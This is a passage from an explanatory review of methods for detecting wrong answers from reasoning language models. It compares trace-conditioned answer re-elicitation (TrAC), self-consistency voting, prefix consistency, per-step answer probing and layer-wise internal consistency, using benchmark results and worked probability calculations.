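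Althoubi combined six signals, of which agreement was the strongest. A classifier that used agreement and the other five, including trace length, token probabilities and the number of hedging words, had no higher average AUROC than agreement alone on benchmarks outside its training data. None of the five compared the answer implied by the trace with the answer the model gave.

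## Does a finished line of reasoning give the same answer when the model is asked again?

Yu and colleagues designed trace-conditioned answer consistency (TrAC), which makes the comparison that Althoubi's six signals leave out. It starts with re-elicitation, then converts the result into an estimated probability that the original answer is right.

1. The model solves the problem once, with some randomness in its choice of words. Yu and colleagues keep the reasoning and the answer *a* separately.
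2. They give the model the problem and its own reasoning, mark the reasoning as finished, and append the fixed cue "The final answer is".
3. The model completes the cue with at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. This gives a second answer, *ã*.
4. A program puts both answers into a standard form and checks whether they are equivalent.
5. The program also records how probable the model found the tokens of *ã*.

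If *ã* has L tokens v₁, …, v_L, and r is the reasoning for problem x, the main measure of probability is the average

$$\ell=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(v_i\mid x,r,\text{cue},v_{<i})$$

An average log-probability of −0.06, for example, corresponds to a typical token probability of about 94%. Yu and colleagues also record the lowest token value, the first token's value, and the average of the first two. With the yes-or-no agreement signal, re-elicitation gives five numbers.

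Full TrAC adds 27 numbers that measure how uncertain the model was while writing the original response. Yu and colleagues divide the response into eight stretches of equal length and average the token probabilities and the entropy in each, which gives 16 numbers. The other 11 are summaries such as the trend over the whole response and the share of tokens with a probability below about 14%. The logistic regression then weights all 32 numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1.

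Yu and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen, Phi and Ministral families on five mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, AIME, OlympiadBench and Minerva, a set of technical quantitative problems. They fitted the regression separately for each of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and scored only questions that hadn't been used to fit it.

### What a match is worth

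The match rates of 87.6% for right responses and 24.7% for wrong ones cover all 30 combinations. If a model is right 70% of the time, the probability that a matching answer is right is

$$\frac{0.70\times0.876}{0.70\times0.876+0.30\times0.247}=\frac{0.613}{0.687}=0.89$$

The same calculation for a mismatch gives 28%. The table repeats it for a model that is right only 30% of the time.

| Accuracy before the check | Answers that match, per 1,000 | Right if they match | Answers that differ, per 1,000 | Right if they differ |
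|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 687 | 89% | 313 | 28% |
| 30% | 436 | 60% | 564 | 7% |

A system that returned only the matching answers would be wrong about one time in nine on the easier problems and four times in ten on the harder ones. On the harder problems, though, a mismatch would almost certainly mean an error.

This calculation assumes that the two match rates stay the same as problems get harder, but they don't. In a test of Qwen3-8B on about 260 Minerva problems, 30.7% of the answers were right and 67.4% matched. Even if every right answer matched, 53% of the wrong answers must have matched too. A matching answer was therefore right at most 46% of the time, compared with the 60% in the table.

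The overall match rates also overstate how well agreement works on a typical benchmark. They imply an AUROC of 0.81, but agreement alone averaged 0.751 when Yu and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each combination. This is probably because the overall rates mix easy and hard benchmarks. The models averaged 94% on GSM8K and 35% on AIME. If answers also match more often on easier benchmarks, pooling the benchmarks widens the gap in match rates between right and wrong answers.

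### Comparison with eight samples

The next table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations. The supervised consensus baseline is a regression on vote share and related statistics, fitted with the same labels as TrAC.

| Signal | Complete traces | Needs labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 1 | No | 0.751 |
| Agreement and likelihood | 1 | Yes | 0.834 |
| Full TrAC | 1 | Yes | 0.894 |
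| Self-consistency | 8 | No | 0.878 |
| Supervised consensus | 8 | Yes | 0.871 |
| TrAC combined with eight samples | 8 | Yes | 0.916 |

Agreement alone is clearly a worse error signal than self-consistency with eight samples, even after adding the likelihood of the second answer. TrAC outperforms self-consistency only when it also uses the 27 measurements of the original response, and then by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.022). The result that favours TrAC therefore applies to a trained combination of signals that includes trace-answer agreement.

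The results by benchmark show which part matters where.

| Benchmark | Agreement and likelihood | Uncertainty in the original response | Full TrAC | Self-consistency | TrAC combined with eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.741 | 0.855 | 0.896 | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| MATH500 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.962 |
| Minerva | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.794 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.905 | 0.843 | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.954 |
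| AIME | 0.926 | 0.726 | 0.944 | 0.925 | 0.965 |

TrAC's largest lead over self-consistency is on GSM8K, where re-elicitation contributes least and the uncertainty measurements alone beat self-consistency. For Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, agreement and likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.490, no better than chance, while full TrAC reached 0.896. Re-elicitation is much stronger on MATH500, OlympiadBench and AIME, but alone it beats self-consistency only on AIME, by 0.001.

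Full TrAC beat self-consistency in 19 of the 30 combinations, lost in ten and tied in one. Its lead also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which accounts for about three quarters of the total difference. Without that model, the average lead falls from 0.016 to about 0.005.

It's hard to say how much of the remaining lead comes from labels. The supervised consensus baseline was meant to measure this, but it does slightly worse than vote share alone, even though vote share is one of its inputs. On GSM8K it scores 0.845, below the 0.855 of the uncertainty measurements, which are also among its inputs. Overfitting can cause this, but the combination of TrAC with eight samples has a similar number of inputs and doesn't have this problem. The baseline therefore probably understates how much labels could improve self-consistency.

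The need for labels may not be a major obstacle in mathematics. When Yu and colleagues fitted the regression on four benchmarks and tested it on the fifth, full TrAC averaged 0.897, as good as when it had labels from the test benchmark. Fitting on some models and testing on another gave 0.884.

A more serious doubt comes from their repeat runs. For two models on two benchmarks, they generated the responses three more times and scored agreement and likelihood again. The AUROCs were far below those in the main results:

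| Model and benchmark | Main result | Average of three repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 0.946 | 0.791 |
| Ministral, MATH500 | 0.928 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 0.940 | 0.835 |
| Ministral, OlympiadBench | 0.923 | 0.781 |

Yu and colleagues present these runs as evidence that the signal is stable, since the three repeats differ little from one another. They don't explain why the repeats differ from the main results by 0.11 to 0.26. The repeats may have used different questions from the main runs; a separate test of sampling settings covered only about 295 of the 500 MATH500 problems. But the gaps are many times larger than TrAC's lead over self-consistency, and nobody has reported how self-consistency did on the repeat runs.

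The saving in time is better established. Re-elicitation took 1.02 times as long as generating a single response, while eight samples took 2.39 times as long. Fewer samples are faster but less accurate. Two took 1.18 times as long as one and had an AUROC of 0.765, and four took 1.58 times as long and had an AUROC of 0.855. The figure for re-elicitation rises from 1.02 to 1.16 if the computer hasn't stored its earlier processing of the trace and has to repeat it. Re-elicitation also needs token probabilities and the ability to continue from a finished trace, which some commercial services don't provide.

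For a system that abstains, TrAC's advantage over self-consistency is greatest at low coverage. Among the 10% of responses with the highest scores, 5.5% were wrong with TrAC and 7.2% with self-consistency. At 50% coverage, the error rates were 18.4% and 19.2%.

### When all eight samples agree

Re-elicitation has a clearer advantage when all eight samples give the same answer. This happened in 7,485 cases, and the answer was wrong in 243 of them. Vote share is 1 in all of these cases, so its AUROC is 0.5. Agreement and likelihood still had an AUROC of 0.839. This is possible because the second answer, and the model's confidence in it, can vary when the original answers don't.

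Finding those 243 errors would still be laborious. An AUROC of 0.84 roughly allows a threshold that flags three quarters of the errors and a quarter of the right answers. That threshold would flag 182 wrong answers and about 1,800 right ones. About 9% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 3.2% of all unanimous answers, so a reviewer would have to check about eleven flagged answers to find one error.

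The 243 unanimous errors were also only about 6.5% of the roughly 3,750 wrong answers implied by the reported accuracies. Most of the improvement from adding TrAC to eight samples must therefore come from cases where the samples disagreed to some extent. Adding TrAC raised the AUROC of self-consistency from 0.878 to 0.916, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.022 to 0.055 for the difference. Excluding AIME, the two together did better than self-consistency alone in 21 of 24 combinations. For anyone who already has eight samples, the extra question seems worth asking, at least in mathematics.

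### Outside mathematics

Self-consistency did better than re-elicitation on the two other kinds of question that Yu and colleagues tested, science questions from GPQA Diamond and reasoning problems about dates. It scored higher in all five combinations of model and question set with at least 15 errors, averaging 0.791, while agreement and likelihood averaged 0.685. The smallest gap was 0.796 to 0.768, for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, and the largest was 0.841 to 0.645, for Ministral on dates.

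Full TrAC might have closed some of the gap, but Yu and colleagues don't give results for it on these questions. They report that regressions fitted on mathematics transferred poorly to the other tasks, and they limit their main claim to mathematics, where a program can check answers.

### Rereading the reasoning or copying its last line

When asked again for its answer, the model might go through the reasoning again and judge where it leads, find the last stated result and copy it, or ignore the reasoning and answer from the question alone.

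Yu and colleagues tested the last possibility by asking for the second answer without the trace. The AUROC was 0.734, compared with 0.834 for agreement and likelihood with the trace. It fell to 0.681 with a trace from a different problem. The problem's own trace therefore adds information, but about 70% of the improvement over chance is available without it. If a model can repeat its answer without reasoning, the question was probably easy, and recognising easy questions raises an AUROC computed across problems.

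Trace length also indicates difficulty, since models tend to write more on harder problems. Across 12 combinations, Yu and colleagues' regression on trace length, token probability and entropy had an average AUROC of 0.844. Adding re-elicitation raised the average to 0.903, so re-elicitation provides information beyond trace length.

Copying is harder to rule out. In about 78% of the traces, the final answer already appears in the reasoning. Yu and colleagues scored the remaining traces separately, and the AUROC of agreement and likelihood was still 0.804, compared with 0.851 when the answer did appear. So the signal doesn't depend on the original answer being there to copy. But the model could still be copying a different value from the trace. If a trace ends at 10 and the model's original answer was 12, which appears nowhere in the trace, the model can reveal the mismatch just by copying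 the 10 when it is asked again.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured how much the last line of a trace affects the answer. They used questions from the HotpotQA and MuSiQue benchmarks that require facts from several paragraphs. The model first wrote a trace, then gave a short answer using the paragraphs and all, part or none of the trace. This resembles how TrAC gets its second answer, because the model continues directly from its own finished reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

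| Benchmark and model | Full trace | Last line only | All but the last line | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 53.1 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 29.9 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 18.2 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 35.9 | 34.7 | 32.2 | 25.6 |

The last line alone does almost as well as the full trace. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the trace without its last line still provides about two thirds of the benefit, perhaps because earlier lines state the same facts. The smaller model benefits much less from the earlier lines.

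Changing the answer stated in a reasoning trace affects the model's final answer more than removing a step. Li, Shi and Li took traces that had led to right answers and replaced the answer in each one with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this made 40% to 64% of the final answers wrong, and in 28% to 42% of cases the model returned the inserted title. Deleting the step closest to a supporting fact made 5% to 16% of the answers wrong.

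They also tested what happens when a trace contradicts the evidence. They edited the paragraphs so that the correct answer changed, and paired each version with the trace written for the other. Every model that continued from the finished trace repeated its outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the reasoning against the evidence made no real difference. It repeated the outdated conclusion 73.6% of the time with this instruction and 72.2% without it.

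Weak models can also read an answer from a strong model's trace, which suggests that stating the answer takes little reasoning once the trace is finished. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had small models state the final answer after reading Qwen3-32B's output on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B read its own output. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger models' full traces to models that solved 16% to 46% of AIME problems by themselves. With the traces, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on average.

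Cheng and colleagues also revealed the traces piece by piece to see when readers first answered correctly. When readers had to answer immediately on AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came earlier, since readers knew some of the answers or could guess them from the options. On logic puzzles whose answer is a filled-in grid, 40.1% came before the trace had stated the complete solution, though by then readers had seen 83% of its parts on average. Copying therefore seems to explain most of the correct answers on problems with a single numerical answer, and fewer elsewhere.

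If the model mostly copies the conclusion of its reasoning when asked again, then asking again can catch an answer that doesn't match the reasoning, but not an error in the reasoning itself, such as expanding 3(x − 2) incorrectly.

Asking differently might make the model depend less on the trace. Li, Shi and Li also sent the trace in a new request, with reasoning switched off and the evidence placed after the trace. Qwen3-14B then followed the current evidence in 60.1% of the HotpotQA conflicts, up from 14.1%. When it reasoned again from the evidence, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it did so in 86.6%, but the total generated text roughly doubled. Yu and colleagues tried neither arrangement as a control, so we don't know whether either would detect more errors in mathematics.

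### Why most wrong answers fail to reappear

If models only copied the conclusions of their reasoning, wrong answers would reappear under re-elicitation much more often than the 24.7% that Yu and colleagues observed. In the multiple-choice study by Ovalle and colleagues, traces supported 91% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers in English, so a model that copied those conclusions would repeat nearly all its errors. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

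Random sampling explains little of the mismatch between the original and second answers. When Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B always choose the most probable token, for both the original response and the second answer, the match rate rose only from 75.3% to 77.1% on MATH500 and fell slightly on Minerva.

Some of the wrong responses may have contained no answer. If a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the response counts as wrong, and the second answer has nothing to match. Yu and colleagues record when an answer is missing but don't report how often this happened. Running out of tokens can be common on hard problems. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3 with reasoning on reached a generous limit of 32,768 tokens on about 0.5% of its MATH-500 responses but on 8% to 9% of its AIME responses.

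A rough calculation shows that missing answers would make disagreement look like a better sign of error than it is. If 100 of the 1,000 responses from a model that is right 70% of the time had no answer, they would be among the 300 wrong responses. Excluding them, the 74 wrong answers that matched would be 37% of 200 wrong responses rather than 24.7% of 300, and the likelihood ratio for a match would fall from 3.5 to 2.4. The probability that a matching answer is right wouldn't change, because none of the missing answers matched, but the share of differing answers that are right would rise from 28% to 41%. A program can detect missing answers without querying the model.

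Long traces that ran out of tokens could explain Qwen3.5-9B's results. It solved 10% of the AIME problems and 35.8% of OlympiadBench, while Qwen3-4B, an older and smaller model, solved 41.7% and 62.7%. Such traces might also distort vote share, because eight blanks could count as eight matching answers. This is speculation without counts of the truncated traces, but it matters because Qwen3.5-9B provides most of TrAC's lead over self-consistency.

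The 16-token limit on the second answer could also cause mismatches. An integer fits easily, but a long algebraic expression or an answer with several parts may be cut off, and then it won't match the original. This would affect right answers as well as wrong ones, and may be one reason why 12.4% of right answers did not reappear.

Disagreement can also mean that a program misread the original answer. For this reason, Jo and colleagues studied re-elicitation as a way to find out what a model had answered. On GSM8K, one widely used rule for extracting answers gave Qwen3-32B a score of 3.3% because it looked for wording that the model seldom used. The best rule gave 93.5%, and asking the model to restate its answer gave 95.0%. Jo and colleagues also had people read the traces from 300 cases in which the extracted and restated answers differed. The readers' labels matched the restated answer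 much more often.

Misread answers can make an error signal look better than it is. If the program misreads a correct answer and marks it wrong, and the second answer differs from the misread version, the evaluation counts this as a detected error. Yu and colleagues reduce the risk by asking for answers in a fixed format and comparing mathematical expressions rather than strings. They don't report checking the mismatches by hand.

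### Repairing a mistake

A wrong answer may also fail to reappear because the model corrects the reasoning. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* while trying to simulate school students. They took wrong solutions to 587 word problems, removed the last one or two lines, which revealed the answer, and asked a model to continue while keeping every mistake. They call a trace forward consistent if the continuation reaches the original wrong answer.

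Capable models often didn't keep the student's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. Showing it five worked examples raised its rate of reaching the student's answer to only 25.7%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, reached the wrong answer in 50.6% of cases and the correct one in 20.3%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which Ikram and colleagues had trained for the task, kept the mistakes most often. It reached the student's answer in 70.2% of cases and corrected the mistake in 4.6%.

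Re-elicitation would be a better error signal if the model repaired mistakes like these instead of copying the trace's answer. A model that corrected the wrong expansion of 3(x − 2) would return 10 instead of 26/3, and the mismatch would reveal an error shared by the original trace and answer. Right answers would still match because there would be no mistake to repair. But the mismatch would then depend on the model's ability to solve the problem, and would no longer show that the original trace and answer disagreed.

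Repair is probably much less common in TrAC, where Yu and colleagues leave the trace complete and allow the model 16 more tokens. Ikram and colleagues removed the stated answer and let the model go on reasoning. Opus 4.6 was also continuing someone else's work on school mathematics that it could easily solve, whereas in TrAC a model reads its own failed attempt.

A model's reasoning and answer can agree even when both are wrong, as one of Ikram and colleagues' examples shows. A woman buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more from her husband, uses 3, and has 12 left. The trace sets up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly finds x = 10, but then subtracts 6 without justification and ends at 4. A model that copies the last line returns 4, although the rest of the work points to 10. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this trace after receiving 4 as the target answer, so it isn't a natural mistake. But a model that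 settles on an answer early and then writes steps to fit it could produce a similar trace, and asking the model again with the complete trace would probably not reveal the error.

Yu and colleagues could estimate how often repair happens by counting the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the second was right, but they don't report this number. If it were large, a system could return the second answer, which would often be better, instead of only flagging the first.

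## Do partial reasoning and hidden layers point to the same answer?

A model that rereads its complete reasoning can copy the conclusion. That is harder in the test that Iwase and colleagues use, because the model has to rewrite the end of its trace. Their measure, prefix consistency, is how often the original answer returns, and they use it to weight the votes in self-consistency:

1. The model answers the question several times.
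2. A program cuts off the last quarter of each response, and the model writes a new ending with a second answer.
3. If the two answers match, that answer gets one full vote. If they differ, each gets a smaller vote, which is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 in the three versions that Iwase and colleagues tested.
4. The answer with the largest total wins.

Here are five invented samples for the equation 3(x − 2) = 24, with a vote of 1/8 for answers that appear only once in a pair:

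| Sample | Original answer | Answer after the cut | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 for 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 for 10 |
| 3 | 26/3 | 26/3 | 1 for 26/3 |
| 4 | 26/3 | 10 | 1/8 for 26/3, 1/8 for 10 |
| 5 | 26/3 | 8 | 1/8 for 26/3, 1/8 for 8 |

A plain vote over the original answers gives 26/3, by three votes to two. The weighted vote gives 10, with 2.125 votes against 1.25 for 26/3 and 0.125 for 8.

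The comparison measures different things depending on where the program cuts each response. If it cut at the start, the second answer would be another independent sample, and comparing the two answers would be self-consistency with two samples. If it cut just before the answer, the method would be close to re-elicitation.

### How often the original answer returns

Iwase and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models on olympiad-level science questions (FrontierScience-Olympiad) and three mathematics competitions (AIME 2025, HMMT February 2026 and Brumo 2025). They drew 128 original samples per problem, or 64 for Ministral3-14B. The table shows the percentages of right answers and of wrong answers that returned, averaged over problems on which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer.

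| Model | FrontierScience (right / wrong) | HMMT (right / wrong) | AIME (right / wrong) | Brumo (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
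| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

How strongly a match indicates a correct answer varies a lot. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, a match is only weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because most wrong answers match too. A mismatch is much more informative there, since it occurred for 38.3% of wrong answers and 4.5% of right ones. For Nemotron3-30B on Brumo, a match is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4.9.

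Prefix consistency had a within-problem AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80, and it beat all five other scores in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Three of the other scores use the token probabilities in the original trace, and two are the model's ratings of its own answer. Three of the five exceptions were with Nemotron2-9B, where the probability the model assigned to its answer being true did better than prefix consistency. For Ministral3-14B, the token-probability scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on every benchmark, so they ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

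The five measures compared with prefix consistency are all confidence scores. Iwase and colleagues didn't include the share of samples that match a response's own answer, although this version of vote share also differs between responses to the same problem. We therefore can't tell from these AUROCs whether prefix consistency ranks responses better than self-consistency does.

A test with GPT-OSS-20B gives some reason to doubt that most of the useful information comes from keeping a long piece of the original trace. If it did, moving the cut from 75% to 25% of the response should have done more harm. The earlier cut, which makes the method more like ordinary resampling, raised the AUROC from 0.726 to 0.780 on AIME and from 0.719 to 0.756 on Brumo, and lowered it by about 0.01 or less on the other two benchmarks.

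### Accuracy for the same number of tokens

The voting results do include a comparison with self-consistency. Iwase and colleagues gave each method the same number of generated tokens, including those in the rewritten endings. For four of the models, a response and its rewritten ending together took 1.25 to 1.34 times as many tokens as the response alone.

Self-consistency's accuracy rises with the number of samples until it reaches a plateau. When answers that didn't return got 1/8 of a vote, the weighted vote reached 99% of the improvement from a single sample to the plateau with 4.6 times fewer tokens than a plain vote in the median combination and 21 times fewer in the best. The size of the saving depends heavily on the 99% target. On FrontierScience, voting raises GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 33.8% to 50.0%. A plain vote needs about 107,000 tokens per problem for 90% of this improvement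 and 2.5 million for 99%, while the weighted vote needs roughly 56,000 and 120,000. Lowering the target to 90% gives up a point or two of accuracy and reduces the saving from 21-fold to about twofold.

Other savings remain when the target is lowered to 90% of the improvement. On AIME, Ministral3-14B reached that target with about 11 times fewer tokens when unrepeated answers counted as a quarter of a vote.

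The gains in final accuracy are smaller than the savings. With 5 million tokens per problem, the weighted vote raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 53.7% to 54.5% on FrontierScience and from 80.7% to 81.4% on HMMT.

When a model's single-sample accuracy is already close to its plateau, stopping sampling early can use fewer tokens than weighting the votes. Nemotron3-30B gets 90.2% on AIME with one sample and 96.7% with many. There, a rule that stopped once one answer was clearly ahead used about a fifth of the tokens of a plain vote, while the weighted vote used more than the plain vote. On FrontierScience with GPT-OSS-120B, the weighted vote used fewer tokens than the stopping rule, at about 5% of a plain vote's tokens compared with 29%. Nobody has tested the two methods together, but they should be compatible because the stopping rule determines when sampling ends and the weighting determines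 how votes are counted.

The second answers aren't more accurate than the first. The original answers had higher average accuracy in 13 combinations and the second answers in seven, a split that chance could easily produce. Models therefore changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, unlike Claude Opus 4.6 when it continued schoolchildren's wrong solutions. The benefit of prefix consistency must come from the weights. Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence, but those weights came from the original response alone, whereas prefix consistency gets its weights from newly generated text.

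### When a minority answer can win

Iwase and colleagues proved how far the weighted vote can improve on a plain one when a problem has only two possible answers. Let π be the chance that a single sample is right, r_C the chance that a right answer returns, and r_W the chance that a wrong answer returns. With two possible answers, a sample whose answer changes gives the same small vote to each, so it has no effect on the result. Only repeated answers count. The right answer appears twice in a fraction πr_C of samples and the wrong one in a fraction (1 − π)r_W. With enough samples, the right answer wins exactly when the first fraction is larger, which is the condition

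$$\pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the threshold is 0.223/(0.660 + 0.223), or about 25%. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. It gives the right answer twice in 19.8% of samples and the wrong answer twice in 15.6%, so the weighted vote is right. A plain vote would be wrong, because it is right only if the model is right more than 50% of the time.

By the same formula, if the program cut each response at the start, a right answer would return with probability π and a wrong one with probability 1 − π, and the threshold would go back to 50%. The weighted vote can therefore select a minority answer only if the kept part of the trace makes that answer return at a higher rate than its share of all responses.

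Real problems differ from the theorem's in several ways. Wrong answers usually split the vote, so a right answer can win a plain vote with less than 50% of the votes. The rate r_W is an average over wrong answers, and the most popular wrong answer may return more often than the others. Samples whose answers change also no longer cancel out, because they can add votes for a third answer.

For problems with many answers, the main condition is that more samples contain the right answer twice than contain any single wrong answer twice. This condition held for GPT-OSS-120B on 64% of the 73 FrontierScience problems where it gave both right and wrong answers. Across all models and benchmarks, this share ranged from 36% to 100%. When the condition held, the version with votes of 1/8 favoured the right answer at least 97.9% of the time.

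The 25% threshold is probably also too low for a typical hard problem. The theorem applies to one problem at a time, but 66.0% and 22.3% are averages, and right answers return less often on harder problems. In Iwase and colleagues' fit for this model on science questions, the odds that a right answer returns fall by a factor of about 2.9 when accuracy on the problem drops by 25 percentage points, while the rate for wrong answers hardly changes. If the 66.0% applies to problems that the model solves half the time, the threshold is about 32%.

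### Asking for an answer after every step

Cutting a trace once gives one comparison, but earlier work tracked the answer through the whole trace. In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) added "So, the answer is (" after each sentence of a model's reasoning and recorded the probability of each answer option. They then removed the added text and let the model continue, so the probes didn't affect the trace.

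Their score for a response combines the average probability of its final answer with how much that probability rose. If p₀ is the probability before any reasoning and p_k the probability after the last of k steps, the score is

$$\text{CoPS}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}p_i+\frac{p_k-p_0}{k}$$

Suppose the probability of the final answer goes from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over three steps. The average is 0.625 and the average rise is 0.167, which add up to a score of 0.79. If the probability had been 0.9 throughout, the score would be 0.90. The score is higher for an answer that the model gave from the start than for one it reached by reasoning.

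Wang, Zeng and colleagues drew five responses per question from seven models and returned the answer of the highest-scoring one. Average accuracy was slightly better than with a majority vote over the same five responses:

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.8% | 63.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 58.8% | 59.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.3% | 91.2% |
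| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 81.4% | 82.3% |

The score did better in 23 of 28 comparisons and worse in five. The differences are all under two points and have no confidence intervals. The models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, predate today's reasoning models. The method also needs single-token answers, such as an option letter.

On MMLU, Llama-2-70B favoured the same option before reasoning and after every step on 52% of questions. It was right on 86% of those and on 39% of the rest. These figures imply that about 70% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones had stayed the same throughout, a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.5. But for the smaller Vicuna-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy was 43% when the answer never changed and 40% when it did, so stability was almost useless as an error signal.

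Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy of unchanged answers to easier questions. If they are right, answer stability should be better at ranking questions than at ranking responses to the same question.

A fall in the probability of the final answer can also indicate a bad step. In one trace, a model attributed the phases of the moon to gravity between the Earth and the moon. The probability of its eventual answer, which was correct and also involved the sun, dropped sharply at that sentence. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a small decision tree on such changes in probability in 200 responses from Llama-2-7B and used it to reject suspect reasoning. Resampling until the tree accepted a response raised the share with error-free reasoning from 62.0% to 75.5%, averaged over the seven models, and took 3.9 samples per question. GPT-4 judged which reasoning was free of errors,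 so these figures include its mistakes.

### When does the answer stop changing?

More recent studies measure how much of a trace a model needs before its answer settles, mainly to save tokens. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) defines the answer convergence ratio as the fraction of the trace after which the answer no longer changes. The most common ratio was close to 0 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, so the reasoning usually made no difference to the answer. It was around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500 and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME.

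*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead measures when an intermediate answer first matches the final one. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after that point. This is consistent with the convergence ratios of 0.8 and 0.9, because a model can reach its final answer before that answer becomes stable. If its successive answers are 10, 8, 10 and 10, the final answer appears at the first step but is stable only from the third.

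*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes when an answer becomes available from when it becomes stable in arithmetic problems. An answer is available if the model can give it correctly when asked at that point, and stable if it remains correct at every later point. The study discards replies in which the model does more calculation before answering, since they would reflect new reasoning. Both measurements use the correct answer, so they would need to be adapted to serve as error signals.

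Answers can also change briefly and then change back. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3 models answer after each sentence and found about three such flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They count a change only once the new answer has lasted for several sentences. By this measure, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, averaged over tasks that include choosing a software tool, where it almost never changed its choice. After the last change, it wrote 760 more tokens on average. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

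*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) comes closest to using convergence to detect errors. It cuts one trace at successive points and has the model finish the reasoning from each point rather than answer immediately. The method then returns the most common answer. In the paper's examples from AIME 2024, the answers often settled quickly when the model was right and kept changing when it was wrong. When Iwase and colleagues tested the method using the same number of tokens as a plain vote over independent samples, it didn't consistently beat the vote. One likely reason is that all the continuations of a trace share its early mistakes.

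### Answers in the middle layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts the output of the last one into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. This approximates what the model would have written had it stopped at that layer, so researchers can check whether the layers agree on an answer without generating more text.

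Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, did this at the point where a model states "True" or "False" after its reasoning. Their measure, internal consistency, is the fraction of earlier layers whose answer matches the final one. If ŷ^ℓ is the answer decoded from layer ℓ and L is the number of layers,

$$\text{IC}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{\ell}=\hat{y}^{L}\right]$$

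The raw readings can be badly skewed toward one answer. On one set of logic problems, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues correct for this by adjusting each layer so that it gives each possible answer equally often.

One of their problems uses invented categories. Its rules include that every jompus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a yumpus and no yumpus is amenable. The question is whether Polly, a jompus, is amenable. In one sample, Mistral-7B followed the rules and answered "False", with an internal consistency of 0.875. In another, it made up a rule that jompuses are impuses, which are amenable, and answered "True". The written reasoning agreed with the answer in both samples, but internal consistency was only 0.656 in the second. The measure can therefore sometimes flag an error that comparing the written reasoning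 with the answer would miss.

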